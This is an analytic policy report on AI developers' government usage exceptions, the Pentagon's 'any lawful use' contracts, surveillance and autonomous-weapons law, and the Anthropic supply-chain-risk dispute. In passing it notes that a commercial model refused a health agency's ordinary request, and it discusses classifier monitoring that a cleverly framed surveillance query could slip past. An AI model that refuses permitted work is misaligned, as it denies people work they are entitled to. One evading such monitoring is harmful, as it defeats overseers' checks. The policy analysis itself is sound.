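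One official also objected that Anthropic was passing moral judgment on how these agencies do their jobs. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* replied that this was as much a legal matter as a moral one, because law enforcement agencies have carried out surveillance without warrants before and a company that stays out of it also protects itself. Anthropic's representative did not address the complaint about law enforcement, but told the outlet that the company had developed Claude Gov specifically for the intelligence community, that the service had clearance for sensitive government work, and that Claude was available to all the intelligence agencies.

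Albergotti compared Claude with Microsoft Office, saying that an agency that buys Excel does not have to worry about whether it is counting weapons or pencils. The comparison explains why officials, who were used to buying software without such conditions, were irritated. It is less persuasive as an argument that Anthropic owed them an exception, because Anthropic had published the restriction before the contractors asked. A model that reads messages and picks out suspects also does much more of the surveillance than a spreadsheet does.

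The quarrel contributed to a wider conflict. That autumn David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate the government through "fearmongering". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the company's break with the Pentagon in February partly to these tensions. The Pentagon talks failed over two uses, one of which was mass surveillance of Americans.

### What other developers publish

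In 2025, OpenAI instead wrote its exception for law enforcement into its public policy. The policy banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti took to imply that lawful monitoring by the police was acceptable. The word "unauthorized" meant that OpenAI didn't need a private exception in many cases, though the phrase doesn't specify who must authorise the monitoring. OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach, with the approval rule and unlisted exceptions in its November 2026 policy. But OpenAI has published parts of its Pentagon agreement, while the fullest account of Anthropic's Pentagon terms comes from a lawsuit.

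Most of what is known about Google's terms for government customers comes from press reports on its April 2026 contract with the Pentagon. Davidson and colleagues found no category of rules on weapons or surveillance in the public terms of either Google or xAI, so xAI had little to make exceptions to. A developer that never published a ban on a use can allow it for a government customer without making an exception.

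It is hard to rank the four companies by how much they have conceded. The Pentagon gave them similar agreements in July 2025, but those agreements may contain different use restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, according to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the court calls undisputed. If he was right, those vendors either had looser terms or chose not to argue about them. But he was negotiating with Anthropic at the time and had good reason to make it look isolated.

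### The case for private exceptions, and the objection

The best argument for exceptions is that government agencies have lawful duties that private users lack. Reading a stranger's messages is usually a crime, but an intelligence analyst may do it as part of a job that a legislature created and courts supervise. A public policy must be strict because it covers millions of people whom the developer cannot identify, whereas a contract covers one known customer. Without exceptions, a developer would have to refuse to support work that agencies are entitled to do or loosen its rules for everyone. The CDC's exception is the easiest to justify, since hardly anyone would object to a health agency asking about disease.

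This argument supports having exceptions, but it doesn't show that they should be private. The obvious argument for secrecy is that detailed terms could reveal to an adversary what an agency uses the model for. That is a fair reason to withhold details of particular systems or operations, but a poor one for withholding broad categories. Anthropic itself published the category of foreign intelligence analysis in 2024, and a statement that the Pentagon may use Claude for offensive cyber operations would reveal very little about any particular operation.

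The objection to these exceptions is that the public cannot find out which rules apply. Anthropic's help-centre index, *Safeguards*, openly lists an article called "Exceptions to our Usage Policy". But someone who read the public policy and the June 2024 announcement in January 2026 would have been wrong about the Pentagon's terms on hacking. The actual terms on hacking emerged only because a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court. Without that case, the 2024 announcement might still be the best public description of the Pentagon's terms. Even the court's summary is partial, and it leaves open whether the ban on disinformation campaigns remained.

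Secrecy also makes it difficult to hold either party to the terms. If a journalist reports that an agency used Claude to break into a foreign network, an outsider who knows only the public policy will think the agency broke the terms, even though its contract may allow the operation. People can also wrongly assume that a secret contract permits something it forbids.

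## What "any lawful use" permits

A contract for "any lawful use" lets the customer do whatever the law allows. The developer's published rules apply only where the contract repeats them, whereas a government exception lifts only some of the developer's bans for one customer. The two uses that worry AI developers most are domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and US law forbids less in both areas than many people would expect.

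### The January 2026 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" Pentagon policy on 9 January 2026. His memorandum on AI strategy, Department of War (2026), required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the under secretary in charge of purchasing 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract to buy AI services.

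The rest of the memorandum is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with authority to waive requirements not set by statute.

That authority matters because statutes are only part of the law on military AI. Congress writes the statutes, but the president writes executive orders and the Pentagon writes its directives. A developer writes, interprets and can change its usage policy. If the contract instead permits any lawful use, the customer's lawyers usually decide what the law allows, and the customer or the president can rewrite much of that law. A court could overrule the lawyers, but only if someone with the right to sue learns of the use, which is unlikely on a classified network.

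Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, gives examples in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* of how far officials can stretch their interpretation of the law. She cites the Bush administration's legal memos on torture and the Obama administration's decision to leave certain civilians out of its count of people harmed by drone strikes. Independent lawyers called such conduct plainly illegal, but the government acted on its own reading of the law.

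It is also unclear whether a use must comply with the Pentagon's directives to count as "lawful". An official who ignores a directive disobeys the department but may not break any law. Under a contract with only the phrase "any lawful use", the developer might have no grounds for complaint.

One argument for the term is that statutes come from an elected legislature, whereas a company can rewrite its usage policy with a few weeks' notice. Shoker thinks AI companies keep their military policies vague to preserve "optionality" for their leaders.

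### Location data from brokers

Suppose a Pentagon office suspects foreign spying around a naval shipyard. It buys location records that a broker collected from ordinary phone apps. Each record has a code for the phone, a time and coordinates, but no name. The office asks a model to find every phone that is regularly near the shipyard, trace each one to its overnight location, match those locations with property records, and flag people whose movements look unusual. Nearly all the people whose phones are traced will be American residents whom nobody suspects of anything.

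If the office demanded the same history from a phone company, it would generally need a warrant. The Supreme Court decided this in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), but that case concerned records the government had forced a company to hand over, not records it had bought. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, argue in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in Anthropic's appeal, that no US statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. They add that intelligence agencies take a narrow view of constitutional protection for data people have shared with a third party. Their evidence includes press reports from 2020 and 2021 that the US military bought location data from ordinary apps and that intelligence analysts used Americans' phone locations without warrants.

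The two groups were supporting Anthropic, so they had reason to stress the gaps in the law. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI both treated buying data as a problem that had to be addressed separately. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) also wrote to Hegseth that his department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. The purchase in the shipyard example is therefore probably lawful, although the constitutional question remains open.

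The analysis is probably lawful too, because the office already holds the data. AI mainly changes how much an office can learn from it. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) warns that models can find links between people and infer their intentions across many datasets, even if the government obtained each dataset legally. Amodei overstated the change in a CBS interview, quoted in The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*, when he said that analysing bought data in this way "was just never useful before the era of AI". The military was buying location data well before it had language models. But following a few hundred phones used to take a team of analysts, and a model could make it cheap to follow millions.

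Some legal limits remain. A list of people who attended a political rally would raise problems under the First Amendment and the Privacy Act, a 1974 law on government records about individuals. The intelligence agencies also have a 2024 policy framework for commercial data, but the executive branch wrote it and can rewrite it. None of these limits clearly prevents the shipyard analysis.

Under an ordinary definition, the shipyard analysis is mass domestic surveillance, because it covers residents in bulk, without individual suspicion. The Pentagon may define the term more narrowly. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the models for it. If the Pentagon counts only illegal monitoring as mass surveillance, it can sincerely promise to avoid mass surveillance and still run the analysis. In July 2026, Warren asked Hegseth whether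 the Pentagon uses, or plans to use, AI on bulk data about Americans.

### A drone swarm

Swarms are already part of the Pentagon's plans. Hegseth's memorandum lists "Swarm Forge", a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, as the first of seven priority projects. The Pentagon also offered $100 million in a prize challenge for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google withdrew from the challenge in February 2026 after an internal ethics review. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027.

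Warren's letter points out that no US law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main restraint is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012 according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

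The table applies these definitions to a swarm built for one of four tasks.

| Task | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a column of tanks that the operator has picked out, with the drones dividing the targets and timing the strikes | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Attack any tank of a certain model found in a given area over the next two hours | Autonomous | Required before development and again before fielding |
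| Shoot down drones in a massed attack on a staffed base, while an operator watches and can stop the swarm | Autonomous, with supervision | Not required |
| Scout an area without weapons | Outside the directive | Not required |

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon in the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". A swarm that can switch between picking its own targets and attacking targets chosen for it also needs the review.

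All armed swarms must meet demanding engineering rules, with or without a senior review. The Pentagon has to test them under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The swarms must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request instructions. Operators need clear controls for switching functions on and off. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

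The directive is much less definite about the role of people. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper called the term flexible and rejected any fixed level of judgment for all situations. Human judgment also does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise it beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to release the swarm. The order to attack any tank of a certain model could therefore comply with the directive even if nobody sees a target before a drone hits it.

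A rule that a person must approve each strike would be stricter, but perhaps not by much if that person has little time to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee operators at least five seconds to consider a strike. In a paper quoted by Axios, the group argues that operators with less time may approve strikes without evaluating them.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop (2026) says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review. Congress knows more because it requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029 and notice of any waiver. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog also found that some of the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines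 for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks to US troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. The president and the Pentagon could revise the directive without asking any AI developer, and a contract for "any lawful use" would give the developer no say in the changes.

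### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, published parts of it the next day and announced additions on 2 March. The table goes through the published terms in order.

| Term | What it adds to existing law |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols | Nothing definite; the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements |
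| The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | Little or nothing, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment and not control |
| The system will not take over other high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same authorities | Nothing |
| AI in weapons must go through the testing in Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023" | Perhaps keeps the 2023 testing rules in force for OpenAI's models |
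| Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, Executive Order 12333 (the president's basic order on intelligence) and Pentagon directives | Nothing |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Little; it leaves room for monitoring under some constraint |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as allowed by the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the use of troops as police) and other law | Nothing |
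| Added in March: no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with commercially acquired personal data | A ban on some surveillance that the law probably allows |

Where the table lists "nothing", the term still makes breaking the law a breach of contract. That gives OpenAI a clear right to end the contract, but no say in how the law is interpreted.

The clause on autonomous weapons is narrower than OpenAI's public promise. OpenAI describes its red line as no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract prohibits this only when the technology directs the weapons independently and some rule requires human control. The Decoder objected that Directive 3000.09 does not require human control. Read literally, the clause would let an OpenAI model direct the swarm that attacks any tank of a certain model. On a more charitable reading, "human control"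 is loose wording for human judgment, and the clause bans only what the directive already rules out.

The March addition is much stronger. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons and explicitly includes bought data. The shipyard analysis would very likely violate it. Critics who said that OpenAI's limits only restated the law were mostly right about the February text, but the amended text goes further than the law on the example Amodei raised.

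Some gaps remain. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may mean that the new ban doesn't protect Americans whose data turns up in a search aimed at foreigners, and Warren asked whether the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". The ban also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could be read to mean that it prohibits only illegal surveillance. That reading is weak, because mentioning purchased data would have little point if the ban went no further than the law. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies are excluded, but neither of the two clauses that OpenAI quotes as the new language contains that exclusion.

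#### If the law changes

OpenAI says that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that use of its models must therefore meet those standards even if the government later relaxes them. This would be a valuable protection, because the government is the customer and could otherwise loosen the limits on its own use.

The published wording supports the claim only in part. The sentence about testing cites Directive 3000.09 with its date. The clause on human control of autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, and phrases such as "applicable law" usually mean the law in force at the time. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle whether later policy changes apply. If they don't, the revision ordered by NSPM-11 could weaken that clause while leaving the old testing rules in place.

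#### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI's main reply to its critics is that the contract's wording is only one of its protections. Another is that the models run only in the cloud. OpenAI believes a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an "edge" device, such as the computer inside a drone, so keeping the models in the cloud rules out such weapons.

The Decoder pointed out that a drone could send its camera images to a server and receive a target in return, with no person involved in the decision. The restriction is still useful in practice, because enemies jam radio links, and a swarm that stops working when it loses its connection is a poor weapon in a serious war. But it only makes autonomous weapons less reliable, and it would matter little where the link is secure.

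The cloud arrangement also does not cover models that OpenAI lets anyone download. Shoker recounts a Bloomberg report that a Pentagon trial for building drone swarms was using OpenAI's open models. A spokesperson said the trial would have to comply with OpenAI's usage policy, but Shoker objects that the policy has several possible readings. The model in the trial turned spoken commands into digital ones. Whether that breaks a ban on developing weapons depends on whether one judges the model alone or the whole system around it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for judging the whole system. It proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

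#### Classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI says its own classifiers help it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and that its cleared engineers and safety researchers provide a further check. This is the best part of its case, because a promise to obey the law is easier to rely on if the supplier can see what the customer is doing. A company that controls its own safeguards can also refuse to help with something the government's lawyers have approved.

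How well this works depends on the request. A classifier would probably notice if someone asked a model to rank targets for a strike. The shipyard analysis would be much harder to recognise, because a table of codes, times and coordinates doesn't show who sold it or whether the phones belong to Americans. OpenAI's staff could ask, but the company does not claim that its staff approve individual uses. The government also grants their clearances and can withdraw them.

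If the staff did discover a violation, OpenAI could end the contract. It says it does not expect to need that power.

#### The argument between OpenAI and its critics

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that critics who do not trust the government to interpret the law honestly should not believe that it would have honoured the explicit bans in Anthropic's contract either. She is right that a dishonest customer can break any promise if the supplier cannot see what it does. But most contract disputes are between people who sincerely read the words differently, and a ban on analysing bought data about Americans leaves far less room for disagreement than a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" does. OpenAI seems to have accepted this when it added the March clauses.

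Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time for OpenAI, was more cautious. He wrote that the company meant its red lines and was "not looking for loopholes", but that "the devil is in the details" and he would watch how the agreement worked in practice. Outsiders cannot watch this themselves because the work done under the agreement is classified.

### What the other companies signed

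Google's April 2026 agreement amends an existing contract and lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Shah (2026), in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, quotes some of the wording, which Reuters could not verify. The two sides state that they do not intend Gemini for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and that it "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control".

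Google's wording explicitly covers target selection, unlike OpenAI's, but is otherwise weaker. It uses "should not", which expresses an expectation, instead of "shall not", which would impose a duty, and the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the contract would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone supervised it appropriately. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios.

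Much less is public about the other companies. xAI agreed in February 2026 to supply Grok for classified systems. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to "any lawful purpose". Oracle (2026) describes its agreement as "for lawful use". Warren quotes the phrase "lawful operational use", which covers all eight companies, from the Department of War's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

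| Company | Permission | Known limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Control of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Binding clauses, most of them tied to existing law; a separate ban on surveillance with bought data | OpenAI |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Neither use "should" happen without appropriate human oversight | Google must help adjust them on request |
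| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Similar, according to Fortune | Not public | Not public |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | Similar, according to Fortune | Not public | Not public |
| Oracle | "Lawful use" | Not public | Not public |
| Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | Not public | Not public |

The undisclosed terms may differ between companies. On the day of the announcement, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalising the details. Warren asked for the full text of all eight contracts. She also asked whether they were identical, whether any company had received narrower terms than the Pentagon had offered Anthropic, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

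Some of these companies probably give up less than others by accepting the term. When hosting companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle agree to lawful use of their own services, they give up few restrictions that had drawn attention. It is unclear what happens if they host a model whose developer has a stricter policy, because a host normally cannot give away the developer's rights.

### What the White House and Congress have done since

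NSPM-11 extended the Pentagon's approach to the intelligence agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The firm reads the second requirement as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, which is plausible but somewhat broader than the wording it quotes.

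This could undermine OpenAI's reply to its critics. OpenAI's agreement lets it run and update its classifiers as it sees fit, and a classifier that blocks a request prevents a use of the system. The memorandum and the agreement might be compatible if the memorandum is aimed at suppliers who could switch off a whole system during an operation. If the Pentagon reads the memorandum more strictly, it will have to ask OpenAI to give up some of the control that distinguishes OpenAI's contract from Google's. There is no public sign yet of which reading the Pentagon has adopted.

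The memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but the shipyard analysis is probably lawful, and the office's own superiors could authorise it. Neither NSPM-11 nor Hegseth's January memorandum covers ordinary purchases by civilian agencies.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The provisions it describes would leave "any lawful use" in the contracts but change what is lawful. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and explain part of what that phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision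 to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and set up a database of failures and near misses.

If these provisions became law, the Pentagon could no longer remove them by rewriting a directive, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. They would bind every contract, including those whose terms are not public. When the committee finished, however, the draft still had to pass the full Senate and be reconciled with the House's version. The draft also supported autonomous weapons, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The swarm that attacks any tank of a certain model would probably remain legal, as long as an operator could watch it and call it off. Much would depend on the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that such weapons work as intended. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

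The committee's text is less specific about protecting Americans from domestic surveillance than the rival bills from several Democratic senators.

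## Whether a supplier may limit what a military does

Anthropic accepted most of what the Pentagon wanted under "any lawful use" but refused two uses of Claude. The Pentagon could have just bought another model, but it also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. The underlying question is whether a supplier may restrict how a military uses its product.

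### The talks and the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which treats most of this history as undisputed. From 4 December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

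A separate dispute began after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the court's opinion, adds that Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Michael, however, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software.

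It is unclear what the executive asked. The California court found no evidence showing whether the concern was Claude's performance, the operation's legality or morality, or something else, and no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it, and Michael wrote that the contract "clearly permitted" it. Neither of Anthropic's limits therefore applied to the operation. It mattered because Pentagon officials thought it revealed something about the company's attitude.

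Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memorandum on 9 January, and the press quoted him as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also warned that he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry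 to serve national defence. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The designations and the removal of Claude

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

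Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported this part of the order. They also told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that one of the designations would not stop contractors from using it as a general tool to write software for a national security system. The law firm Wiley lists these assurances in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

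After the announcements, Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from 2010, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which Congress passed in 2018. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contractors. Civilian agencies had already begun to comply with the president's order. The State Department and the Treasury stopped using Claude, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic expected the measures, if they remained in force, to cost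 it at least half, and possibly all, of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. Her injunction did not cover the designation under the 2018 law, which only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the 2018 law designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

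It is unclear how much of Claude the Pentagon has removed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. But the government's lawyers argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. According to press reports cited by the California court, the NSA was starting to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model offered for defensive cybersecurity, in April. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the department was apparently still adopting an Anthropic model while it was removing others.

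### What the two limits cover

The Pentagon's version of the usage policy always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". The California court quotes no definition of either phrase. In the table, both have their ordinary meaning.

| Use of Claude | Would it break a limit? |
|---|---|
| Ranking targets for an officer who approves each strike | No, because a person decides |
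| Directing drones that choose and kill people without further approval | Yes |
| Directing drones that shoot down unmanned aircraft by themselves | Unclear, since the attack may kill nobody |
| Breaking into a foreign computer network without supervision | Probably not, unless people die as a result |
| Analysing millions of foreigners' messages | No |
| Following one American suspect | No, because it is not mass surveillance |
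| Tracing thousands of phones near a US shipyard with bought data | Very probably, though "Americans" might not include foreign residents |

The first row leaves the most room for harm. Suppose Claude works from old records, mistakes a school for a barracks and puts it on a target list. If an officer approves the strike, children may die without anyone breaking either limit. Anthropic's worry about reliability applies here too. The officer is supposed to catch the mistake, but probably won't with only a few seconds and no other source of information. How well a ban on autonomous warfare protects civilians therefore depends on how well humans check the targets.

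The two limits also have different justifications. Anthropic opposes autonomous warfare because it believes Claude cannot yet do it reliably, so a better model could remove the objection. Its opposition to mass surveillance is partly technical, since Amodei warned that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But the company also regards domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Defense News, and a more capable model would make that problem worse.

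Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. This offer became important to the Pentagon's case.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argues that elected governments decide how to use force, that a supplier's limit on its product amounts to a veto over those decisions, and that such a veto is dangerous in wartime.

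Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic agreed with much of this. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But a government's right to decide whether to use force doesn't entitle it to buy any product on any terms. A company can refuse to make weapons without taking over the government's decision to go to war. If the government needs to compel a supplier, it can try the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use but did not.

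Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a company that remains a critical supplier while keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a better version of the argument because it explains why the Pentagon might object to Anthropic's terms but not to a company that never sold it anything.

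The second premise, that a limit is a veto, is weaker. Someone with a veto can stop a particular decision as it arises. Anthropic set its limits in advance, could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and could not switch the model off. OpenAI can probably block a request as it happens, if its classifiers work as it says, yet the Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI on the day it cut ties with Anthropic. The department could answer that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and so had less reason to block anything, but then the dispute is more about whether a supplier will accept a principle than about its practical power over operations.

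Michael's best evidence of a veto is the offer of 4 December, since a commander who has to telephone a company before acting needs its permission. But the offer would have loosened a ban that otherwise allowed no exceptions. The California court found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions. A commander might still reasonably prefer a flat ban, which can be planned around, to an exception that depends on which person at the company takes the call.

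The third premise is that Anthropic poses a danger. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic answered with detailed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contest this. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael repeated the warning about a mid-operation shutdown. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were telling the California court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Their stated concern was now that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

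Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit thought the risk from future versions was enough. He said at the 19 May hearing that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the next one, because AI would be "totally different" in three months. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he and Judge Neomi Rao also raised the Pentagon's concern about Claude's opacity. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, but testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, many of which arise in war.

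The danger is real but not specific to Anthropic, because any model trained to refuse some requests may refuse at a bad moment, as the commercial Claude did for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted, and the evidence for that was mostly the company's arguments in the press and one executive's questions about one operation.

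### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case also has three premises: developers know where their models fail, the law lags behind what AI makes possible, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere.

Amodei relied on the first premise in an email to Michael on 15 January. He wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A developer sees millions of uses and runs tests that no customer could easily repeat. But the Pentagon knows more about how Claude performs on classified work, because it tests the models on realistic tasks and Anthropic cannot see the prompts. Anthropic strengthened this objection in court when it rebutted the claim of hidden sabotage by stressing how thoroughly the Pentagon evaluates each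 version. If those tests can find sabotage, they may also be able to show whether Claude is reliable enough to use in a weapon.

Knowing where a product fails also supports warning a military more directly than it supports banning a use, because armies regularly accept risks that manufacturers advise against. Anthropic would answer that a mistake in autonomous warfare kills people who never accepted the risk, and that the company would have helped to kill them. That is a moral reason to refuse, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic knowing more than the Pentagon.

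The second premise is better supported. Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways that lawmakers did not anticipate. For example, an agency can probably buy location data in bulk and analyse it, though it would need a warrant to demand the same data. Critics can reply that Congress should close such gaps, because voters can remove legislators but not Amodei. That is a fair objection to a company that tries to set rules for everyone, but Anthropic's limit applied only to its own model and left Congress free to permit or ban the practice for all suppliers. Until Congress does either, every supplier is choosing whether to help, including those that agree to "all lawful uses".

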